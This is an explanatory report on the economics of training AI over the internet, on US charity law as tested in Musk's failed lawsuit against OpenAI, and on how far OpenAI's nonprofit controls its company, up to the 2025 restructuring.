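A full update for this model would be about 288 gigabytes. The software compresses it by dividing it into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeping only the 64 largest in each block. It uses 2 bits to store each of those numbers and 12 to record its position. This shrinks each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and the whole update to about 2 gigabytes. The participant saves most of what the software left out and adds it to the next update. Sharing updates took only about 70 seconds per round, so the machines spent 94.5% of their time on training.

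Strangers may also send useless or copied updates to collect a reward. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests a sample of the updates to see whether they improve the model. It also checks whether an update helps more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text. If it doesn't, the participant probably skipped the work or copied someone else's.

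### The largest runs and who paid

Four projects show how far training over the internet had come by mid-2026. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
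| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 on up to 112 GPUs from participants it had approved. In 2025 the company used more than 800 machines to generate practice answers for INTELLECT-2, an existing model it was training to reason better. It then trained INTELLECT-3 in a conventional centralised setting.

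Nous Research also restricted its Consilience run to approved participants. The saved copy of the model that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Nous then ended the test run and announced a move "from provability to performance" in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, which doesn't say who paid for the machines.

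Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B, and at least 70 participants did. They earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for AI work, so they weren't volunteers in the usual sense. Bittensor pays them by issuing new tokens, so existing holders in effect bear the cost, much as SingularityNET's holders do.

Few people could afford to join Covenant-72B's training run. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which together cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. About 17 participants contributed to each round on average, so renting their machines would have cost roughly $20,000 a day. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on the MMLU benchmark, slightly higher than a 2023 Meta model of similar size, which scored 65.6%.

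Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, tried to lower the cost of joining by giving each machine only a slice of the model, so that a participant would need just one older GPU, at about $1.25 an hour. For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos rented 48 of these GPUs in five US data centres. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of a normal data centre, and the company stopped it after two days to save money. At the quoted price, the GPUs would have cost only about $2,900.

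Orion-100B has the most parameters of the four models but by far the least training. Its training run processed about 9,000 tokens a second, and at that rate it would need almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on. Cruz fairly describes the run as a test of the method, but it didn't produce a finished model.

### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about one-thousandth as much computing as the leading companies' biggest models. Covenant-72B was still in training then, but its final total falls within the range that Epoch used. Marin's run, on chips in one company's data centres, took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). That is more than five times Covenant-72B's total, but only around 1/200 of what Epoch's figures imply for the largest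 models of 2025.

The computing used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about five-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts the trends will continue, because the projects would need someone to supply the computers. At its peak, Folding@home could have supplied enough computing in 100 days to train a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch thinks the present networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, but doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

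Adding participants also makes training less efficient. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch estimates that a network of 10,000 machines might need six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result. Better methods for distributed training could help the large companies too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that they can use the same techniques to spread one run across several of their own data centres.

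### When the support stops

If a donor stops providing computing, anyone who has downloaded a finished model can keep using it. A project that is still training its model is more vulnerable, because it can continue from a saved copy only if it finds other machines and can get its software to run on them.

EleutherAI reduced the risk of losing donated computing by borrowing from several sources, including the US government. With LAION and the Canadian institute Mila, it won time on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Biderman urged the Senate forum to fund more public computing for researchers. Public computing wouldn't depend on one company's marketing budget, but researchers would have to compete for it and a government could cut it.

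Bittensor was supposed to avoid such dependence by having no single owner. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, a month after announcing its model. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and cutting off Covenant's token payments (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Those payments were the team's income, according to Unchained. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend them (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*).

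Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours of Covenant's announcement, before recovering slightly. The fall also reduced the value of what the network could pay everyone else. Later that month, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a model about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B without the team that had built the smaller model.

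## What a charity owes its donors and the public

A US charity owes the public a duty to use everything it owns for the charitable purpose in its founding documents. Donors generally can't take their money back or tell the charity how to spend it, and most can't sue if they think it has abandoned its purpose. Elon Musk tried to overcome these limits in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in 2026. He lost because he sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a duty.

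### Gifts, conditions and contracts

A donor can add to a charity's general duty by giving money for a narrower purpose or by making a contract.

| Arrangement | Example | What the charity owes | Who can usually enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose gift | Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI | To spend it on its mission | The attorney general and the charity's directors |
| Restricted gift | A gift to a hospital for medical research | To spend it only on that purpose | The same people and, in some states, the donor |
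| Contract | An agreement that the money moves to another charity if the first breaks the terms | To keep the agreed terms | The donor, as a party to the contract |

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use particular property only for a charitable purpose. In California, according to a January 2026 order in Musk's case reproduced by FindLaw, it requires a person (the settlor) who shows an intention to create the trust, some property, and a charitable purpose. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of US trust law, a gift to an institution to support medical research creates a trust in this sense, but a gift for the institution's general purposes does not.

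Lawyers sometimes use "charitable trust" more loosely, to say that a charity holds all its assets in trust. OpenAI cited a 1953 California decision to that effect in its brief, but mainly argued that Musk's gifts had created no separate trust that he could enforce.

Musk made one gift with a clear purpose, Teslas for four OpenAI employees he named, and those employees received the cars. His cash donations came with no written terms that specific.

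A donor who gives for general purposes also risks the charity reinterpreting or rewriting its mission. In its 2015 founding certificate, OpenAI promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In the 2020 version, it promised only to "seek to distribute it". Even the 2015 wording let OpenAI judge when openness was applicable. The Singularity Institute made a larger change, from building AGI to warning against it, and an early donor who had simply supported its work would have had little basis for a claim.

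### Assets locked to a purpose

A charity can sell its assets, including to a for-profit company, but it must get a fair price and use the proceeds for its charitable purpose. If a charity sells a laboratory worth $50 million to a director's company for $10 million, the buyer has in effect taken $40 million from the public.

Federal tax law backs this up with a ban on private benefit. If a public charity pays its chief executive $2 million for work worth $1.5 million, the executive must return the $500,000 excess and pay a 25% tax on it, or $125,000. An executive who doesn't return the excess faces a further tax of 200%, or $1 million. In serious cases the charity can lose its tax exemption. The ban also covers outsiders, who may profit only as a by-product of the charity's work.

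This rule seems to have worried OpenAI. In February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that partly aimed to end the nonprofit's formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". A charity that runs a business largely for its investors' profit risks having its tax exemption questioned. Giving up control would reduce that risk, but it would also remove the charity's main way to hold the business to its purpose.

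Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had already emptied the charity by moving all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit company it created in 2019. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion.

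That is a good answer to the question of whether the charity received enough money. It is weaker if the charity's purpose was to keep a dangerous technology under charitable control, because $200 billion doesn't restore that control. In that case, the answer depends on how much power the nonprofit kept.

### Who may sue

The state attorney general acts for the public and can sue a charity that misuses its assets. Under California law, the charity, its officers and directors, and people with a contractual or property interest in the assets can also sue. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, so he couldn't sue as a director. A private person can ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, as a "relator", but the attorney general refused Musk's request.

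He therefore had to show that a donor could sue in his own right. US courts traditionally did not allow this, and the 1959 edition of the *Restatement* explicitly excluded settlors from those who could enforce a charitable trust. The California Supreme Court loosened the rule in 1964 by allowing people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees, to sue. The 2012 volume of the *Restatement* listed settlors among those who may enforce a charitable trust.

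The case over the UCLA professorship helped Musk show that he could sue. UCLA accepted the donor's money but failed to appoint a suitably qualified surgeon. When the donor sued, UCLA argued that only the attorney general could bring such a case, but a California appeals court disagreed in 2005. OpenAI said the court did so because the donor had a contract under which UCLA could lose the money. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case, pointed out that the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor. She ruled that Musk could sue both as a settlor and as someone with a special interest.

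Her ruling makes practical sense. An attorney general supervises thousands of charities and can't investigate every broken promise, while a large donor has the money and motivation to pursue one. But a donor may also have other motives. Musk owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Courts have traditionally restricted the right to sue partly to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. Defending this case must have cost OpenAI a great deal, even though it won.

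Volunteers have a weaker legal claim than donors. When Musk pointed to the time and reputation he had put into OpenAI, OpenAI replied that a trust needs property and that labour isn't property, citing a 1951 California decision. On that view, a programmer who volunteered for EleutherAI for a year would have no trust to enforce, even if the group had clearly promised to keep its models open.

### When the money comes through a donor-advised fund

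Musk's cash had reached OpenAI through donor-advised funds and its temporary sponsor, YC.org, and he had given it to them irrevocably and without conditions.

OpenAI argued that this left Musk with nothing to enforce. It said that if anyone had created a trust, it was Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, which had made the donations, and that there was no evidence any of them had attached conditions. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. Philip Pinkert had sued the sponsor of his donor-advised fund over its fees, and the court held that he couldn't sue because he had no right to advise on how the sponsor paid them.

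Gonzalez Rogers thought OpenAI was reading that decision too broadly. Musk was suing the charity that received the money, not the funds. He had kept the right to advise the funds and used it to send money to OpenAI. He also claimed to have attached conditions, which Pinkert had not. She added that ruling the other way would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

The ruling doesn't fully explain how a condition on Musk's gift could still apply after the money passed through Fidelity. If Musk gave to Fidelity unconditionally and Fidelity gave to OpenAI unconditionally, any condition must come from what he and OpenAI told each other directly. A court could reasonably enforce such an understanding, since everybody knew the money came from him. But Gonzalez Rogers's decision doesn't bind other courts, and another judge could just as reasonably decide that a donor who accepts a tax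 deduction for giving up control can't later reclaim some of that control.

### From 26 claims to three

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew that case in June. He filed the federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024 and eventually made 26 claims, including breach of contract, racketeering and false advertising. The judge dismissed many of them early and set others aside for a possible later trial.

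In March 2025 the judge in Musk's lawsuit refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case continued. According to Fortune (2025), she indicated that the decision depended on whether Musk's donations had created a trust. If they had, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told the magazine that without a binding contract a donor couldn't stop a nonprofit from converting to a for-profit company.

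Musk gave up his remaining contract claim in October 2025, after the judge made him choose between it and unjust enrichment. In the January 2026 order she let four claims against OpenAI go to trial. That didn't mean she thought he was right, because at that stage a judge has to read the evidence in favour of the person suing and ask only whether there is a real dispute. Days before the trial he also dropped two fraud claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. Three claims remained:

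- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk said OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had taken gifts meant for an open-source nonprofit and used them to build a closed, profit-seeking company.
- **Unjust enrichment.** A court can order people to give up a benefit that it would be unfair for them to keep, even if they never signed a contract.
- **Aiding and abetting.** Microsoft would be liable if it knew that OpenAI was breaking its duty and gave it substantial help.

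For the claim against Microsoft, the judge relied partly on a 2018 email from Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email shows that Scott saw the problem early, but his worry about donors' reactions doesn't establish that he knew OpenAI was breaking the law.

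### Did Musk attach conditions?

Musk testified before the trial that he gave money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. His lawyers had no signed document with these terms and relied on messages. In 2015 Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." He said he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit that would distribute safe AI widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

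Musk's September 2017 ultimatum about staying a nonprofit comes closer to a condition. Altman replied the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Brockman gave similar assurances, but after a meeting with Musk that November he wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie".

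These notes are damaging evidence about Brockman's honesty. They are less useful for proving a trust, because Musk had made most of his donations by September 2017, and a condition set then could hardly apply to money that OpenAI had already received and spent.

OpenAI pointed to its tax returns and audited accounts, which reported no restricted gifts. Musk had access to them and didn't object. OpenAI also argued that his supposed conditions merely repeated its public mission, which every donor supports. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no testimony or document showed any restriction. She reminded jurors that Musk had taken part in many discussions about creating a for-profit subsidiary.

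Gonzalez Rogers had rejected the argument about OpenAI's mission in January. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital to support medical research can create a trust, even though research is already part of the hospital's work. Likewise, a donor could give to a nonprofit on the condition that it remain a nonprofit.

The comparison only partly helps Musk. A hospital can easily tell whether it has spent money on research, but "remain a nonprofit" is harder to apply to OpenAI. The charity is still a nonprofit, but it put its laboratory into a company that it said it controlled. Musk needed to show that his condition covered the whole enterprise, and his 2015 messages don't mention subsidiaries.

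### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their positions. He also asked for up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the claim at $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, put it at up to $180 billion. The $134 billion figure has the best support because Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, presented it in court. He attributed that much of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, which would be about 3,500 times what Musk gave.

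In an April court filing, OpenAI (2026) complained that Musk had abandoned the only remedy he had been pursuing and substituted new ones just before the trial, and it called this part of a public relations campaign. Sending the money to the charity suited the claim, though, because a charitable trust exists for the public's benefit. If a donor proves a breach, the assets would normally return to their charitable purpose rather than go to the donor.

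The nonprofit owned about a quarter of the company, so if the company had paid the whole $134 billion remedy, the nonprofit would indirectly have borne about a quarter of the cost.

### Why the claims were too late

California allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. The clock starts when the person suing discovers the breach or should have discovered it, so Musk's claim was too late if that happened before 5 August 2021. The limit for his unjust enrichment claim was only two years. These are the main events on which the two sides relied:

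- September 2017: Musk accuses the other founders of using his money to create a start-up.
- August 2018: Altman sends him the proposed terms of the for-profit company. He doesn't reply.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces the company, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it.
- July 2019: Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion.
- September 2020: Musk makes his last payment. The same month he writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft".
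- January 2023: Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion.
- August 2024: Musk files the federal lawsuit.

Musk said he had suspected wrongdoing for years but recognised the breach only when he learned of the $10 billion deal. IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* quotes testimony in which he compared his earlier suspicions to thinking that someone might steal your car. He said Altman's reassurances had persuaded him to wait.

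Musk had some evidence for this. Altman told him about the company in 2019 and wrote that investors "should never expect a profit". But returns had to pass a cap of more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in what was left. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap, or told him that nearly all the charity's intellectual property had moved.

OpenAI argued that the important facts had been public since 2019. Eddy also said that any trust ended with Musk's last payment in September 2020, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk's public remark that month that a company had captured the charity was probably the hardest evidence for him to explain. Someone who believes that has good reason to investigate, and Musk filed the federal suit almost four years later.

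### The verdict and the appeal

The trial opened on 27 April 2026, and the jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before the August 2021 cut-off (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). They did not decide whether a trust existed, whether OpenAI had broken it or whether anyone had unjustly profited.

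The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She immediately accepted its finding and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, though reports differ on whether the jury decided that claim separately. She told the parties that a brief written ruling would follow.

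Musk's lawyer, Molo, called the time limit a technical defence. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's team, said the decision was substantive because it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. But the jury wasn't asked about Musk's motives, and a donor with good motives would also have lost given the same dates.

The time limit for a donor to sue doesn't start until the donor has reason to discover the breach, so Musk overstated the danger when he called the ruling a "free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His criticism is stronger when the change is gradual. If a charity moves away from its purpose in small steps, a donor who sues early may have little to complain about, and one who waits may be too late. The attorney general has more time, since California allows the state ten years to enforce a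 charitable trust.

Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the western states. A party normally has to wait until the trial court has resolved every claim, and his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. Molo therefore expected to ask for permission to appeal early, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The antitrust claims look hard to win. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, quotes the judge saying the industry has "a lot of competition".

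An appeal on the time limit would also be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and what Musk knew in 2021 is a question of fact. He would have a better chance if he could show that the judge misstated the law, for example on when a gradual breach begins, but even then he would probably win only another trial.

### What a future donor can do

The case was decided on timing, so it did not settle whether informal messages can create a charitable trust or whether a donor can require an entire research group to stay nonprofit. The January order is encouraging for donors, but it established only that Musk was entitled to a trial.

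A donor who cares about such terms should put them in a signed agreement before paying. The agreement should say what the money is for, whether the terms cover subsidiaries, and where the money goes if the charity breaks them. It also helps to require yearly reports and to give directly, though a donor-advised fund is more convenient. A donor who sees a breach has to act within the time limit and not rely on reassurances.

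Money that the charity has already spent is hard to recover, so a large donor may do better to give in instalments. Few charities will negotiate terms for a $100 gift, so small donors have to rely on the directors and the attorney general.

Strict conditions can also do harm. If Musk had made OpenAI sign a promise in 2015 to publish everything, it might have had to release a model its own researchers considered dangerous. Courts can modify a charitable purpose that has become impossible or impractical, but that takes time and they may refuse. Agreeing on a process instead, such as approval by independent directors before any major transfer of assets, would leave more room for unforeseen events.

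### Why token buyers have less protection

People who bought SingularityNET's tokens in 2017 were paying a foreign foundation for a digital product, not making a gift, so there was normally no donor's trust to enforce. American buyers also can't expect a US attorney general to supervise the foundation's mission the way California supervises charities with assets in the state.

A foreign foundation still has legal duties. In the Netherlands, for instance, a public prosecutor or an interested party can ask a court to remove a foundation's director for serious mismanagement. But a token buyer would have to persuade the court that owning tokens made him an interested party, and removing the director wouldn't get his money back. The legal costs would exceed what most buyers had spent on their tokens.

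Unlike donors, token buyers can sell their tokens if somebody still wants them, and can sue for fraud or breach of contract if the seller misled them. Token holders are suing Ocean Protocol in New York, but they first have to show that the court has authority over the defendants. This was less of an obstacle for Musk, because OpenAI had an office in San Francisco.

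## How far a nonprofit can control an AGI company

A nonprofit can own a small part of a company and still choose all of its directors. It can also have the right to choose them and be unable to use it. OpenAI's nonprofit has been in both positions, so it helps to look at three things separately:

- **Formal control** is the legal right to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- **Economic interest** is the nonprofit's share of the company's value.
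- **Practical control** is the ability to use the legal right when staff, investors or business partners object.

Formal control doesn't require a large economic interest. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish nonprofit, owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, 2025) lists Rolex as another European company controlled by a foundation. Such companies have been rarer in the United States, partly because a private foundation and its insiders together normally can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares. OpenAI's nonprofit is exempt from that limit because it is a public charity.

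### The capped-profit company

When OpenAI brought in investors in 2019, it moved its research into a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners put in money but have little say. The nonprofit owned the general partner outright. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that this gave the nonprofit's board control of the partnership and of a further company below it, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit didn't need to own most of either.

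Every investor signed an agreement that put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. The lower company warned in its documents that it might never make money, and advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Under the first-round cap of 100 times the investment, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. If it came to $300 million, the investor would keep all of it. Later investors were to have lower caps.

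The cap therefore gave the nonprofit a large economic interest only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2019 that, if they succeeded, they expected to create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff.

### Caps compared with a fixed stake

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit 26% of the company. A simple model shows when that was a good exchange. Let V be the value of the company and C the most that all the investors and employees together could receive under their caps. Under the caps, the nonprofit gets whatever is left, V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. With the fixed stake it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when:

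V − C = 0.26V, so 0.74V = C, and V = C / 0.74

The judge in Musk's lawsuit put the total cap at more than $250 billion. If the cap were exactly $250 billion, the break-even value would be about $338 billion.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's claim under caps | Nonprofit's claim at 26% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $130 billion |
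| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,750 billion | $1,300 billion |

The nonprofit valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. If that was a 26% stake, the whole company was worth about $539 billion, and the nonprofit would have had $289 billion under the caps. On these figures, it gave up about half of its claim in the exchange.

That conclusion depends heavily on C, which grew as new investors came in. If C had reached $400 billion, the break-even value would have been $541 billion, almost exactly what the company was worth.

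The model also uses the same V in both cases, although investors will usually pay more for uncapped shares. Suppose the caps had limited the company's value to $400 billion. With C at $250 billion, the nonprofit's claim would have been $150 billion, and a 26% stake would match that if the company were worth $577 billion without them. OpenAI made roughly this argument for removing the caps, since it needed capital that investors wouldn't provide on the old terms.

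The caps are also riskier for the nonprofit than a fixed 26% stake. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of ending up worth $100 billion and a 10% chance of ending up worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get an average of $475 billion under the caps, but nothing nine times out of ten. With 26%, it would always get something, but the average would be only $153 billion. A nonprofit that wants to make grants soon should therefore prefer the fixed stake. If its purpose is to share out the gains from AGI, it should probably prefer the caps, because it was set up for the $5 trillion outcome.

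The model omits the timing of payments. Under the 2019 agreements, the general partner could reinvest all the cash, so the nonprofit might have waited decades for its share. The model also omits the nonprofit's rights to further shares, which the nonprofit valued at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI said the nonprofit would receive significant additional shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. Those shares would restore some of the nonprofit's gain from an extreme success, but it no longer has a claim to everything above a ceiling.

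### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board used its formal control most forcefully on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed the other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Toner later wrote that the decision was about whether the board could supervise the company effectively. Aprill and colleagues also describe an earlier dispute over a report that Toner co-wrote. The report said that ChatGPT's release had created a sense of urgency among OpenAI's competitors, who tried to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. If so, this is evidence that a leading laboratory can make its rivals rush, whatever its intentions.

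Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and about 95% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Many of them had a financial interest in the for-profit company, and the dismissal had put at risk a planned sale of existing shares that valued it at $86 billion. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former head of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

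The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the staff could make that right useless by leaving. The Alliance for Justice, a US association of advocacy groups, writes that the directors didn't foresee this power. If they had refused to reinstate him, the nonprofit would have kept the name, the code and the models but lost most of the people who knew how to improve them. Those people could have continued the same research at Microsoft, which had no duty to the nonprofit's mission. Even directors who wanted OpenAI to slow down therefore had reason to doubt that keeping him out would help.

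Aprill and colleagues suggest that the employees' protest would have meant more if they hadn't stood to profit from the company's valuation. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that money decided the matter. The directors gave the staff very little explanation, and many employees may have trusted Altman more. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the affair, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required dismissal. A board with a clearer case, a successor in place and Microsoft's agreement might have won.

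It would still have needed all of that because it had no other source of money. Gifts to the nonprofit had almost stopped by 2021, and the company depended on Microsoft for computing. A nonprofit can survive a walkout more easily if it can pay for its own laboratory.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's formal control of the company, which had allowed the nonprofit's board to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. The for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation and run the business itself. In exchange, the nonprofit would receive shares, which would give it a clearer economic interest in the company. Independent advisers would help set the value of the shares, and the nonprofit would spend the proceeds on health, education and science.

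The company then tried to win support for the nonprofit's new role. In April 2025 it announced a commission of advisers that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment. According to Fortune (2025), the timing suggested that the commission was only partly about philanthropy.

Aprill and colleagues had set out much of the law a year earlier. Directors can change a charity's purposes or dissolve it if they follow the proper procedures, but its existing assets must remain in charitable use. Delaware courts have gone further and treated a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. On that reading, OpenAI's nonprofit couldn't simply exchange its laboratory for a fund that pays for good causes.

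Opponents of the plan built on this argument. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, pointed out that the charity's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only a means to that end. Money for hospitals and schools doesn't replace the power to steer AGI if steering it is the charity's purpose.

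Loui and Horwitz, in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, argued that the law lets a charity abandon its purposes only in extraordinary circumstances, and they saw none in OpenAI's case. They added that the nonprofit would in any case need to receive fair market value for its assets, be independent of the company, and keep the same mission. Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to act, in a document published by the San Francisco Foundation. They argued that everything OpenAI's charity owned was in a charitable trust, which the attorney general had a duty to enforce.

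The other side argued that a charity can sell assets for a fair price and that its directors have wide discretion over how to pursue the mission. Federal tax law adds few restrictions, because the Internal Revenue Service mostly requires that a charity have some valid charitable purpose, and a charity can report a change of purpose on its yearly return. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

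The two sides disagree mainly about whether a charity can sell control. The opponents have the better reading of the founding documents, which are about the technology and who benefits from it. But controlling a laboratory that has run out of money would do little for humanity. A defender could say that the nonprofit should give up control if that is the only way to keep OpenAI at the forefront of AI. That defence required OpenAI to show that investors would accept nothing less, but it later went ahead with a restructuring that left the nonprofit in control.

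### Musk's offer and the reversal

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later and said OpenAI was not for sale. Musk told the court hearing his lawsuit that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion, and OpenAI later called the bid a sham.

The bid was awkward for OpenAI even if Musk never expected to complete it. The nonprofit had to get a fair price, but it would have been dealing with a company that its own directors ran, and no outside buyer had tested the price. The bid was 62% of the $157 billion at which investors had last valued the whole company, and a price much lower than the bid would have been hard to defend. But a rival may pay more than something is worth to stop a competitor, so the bid was only rough evidence of a fair price.

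On 5 May 2025, OpenAI reversed its plan and said the nonprofit would keep control. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and replace its capped claims with ordinary shares. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and holding "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025), a commentary published two days later, treats the reversal as a practical admission that the original plan was illegal. That goes too far, since companies often change lawful plans to avoid a fight with regulators, but the reversal does suggest that the attorneys general had more influence than the open letters.

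Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's planned conversion, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

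In early 2024, Aprill and colleagues called Delaware "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits and worried that regulators' depleted budgets would prevent them from doing much. Both states in fact investigated for a year or more, but the publicity around the case helped, and an obscure charity could hardly count on the same attention.

### What Delaware and California required

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California each agreed not to object in return for commitments, but neither formally approved it. Delaware listed the commitments in its announcement, and California wrote them into a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main commitments overlap, but California's are more detailed.

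| Subject | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The same, for as long as the Foundation keeps a special class of shares |
| Mission | The company's mission is identical to the Foundation's | The same, and the company must report publicly on its progress at least once a year |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | The same, written into the company's certificate of incorporation |
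| Safety committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt releases | The same, with a contract that gives it an effective right of approval |
| Foundation's access | It can use the company's research, models and staff | The same, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements |
| Notice to the state | In advance of significant changes in governance | At least 21 days before certain changes, including a change of control |

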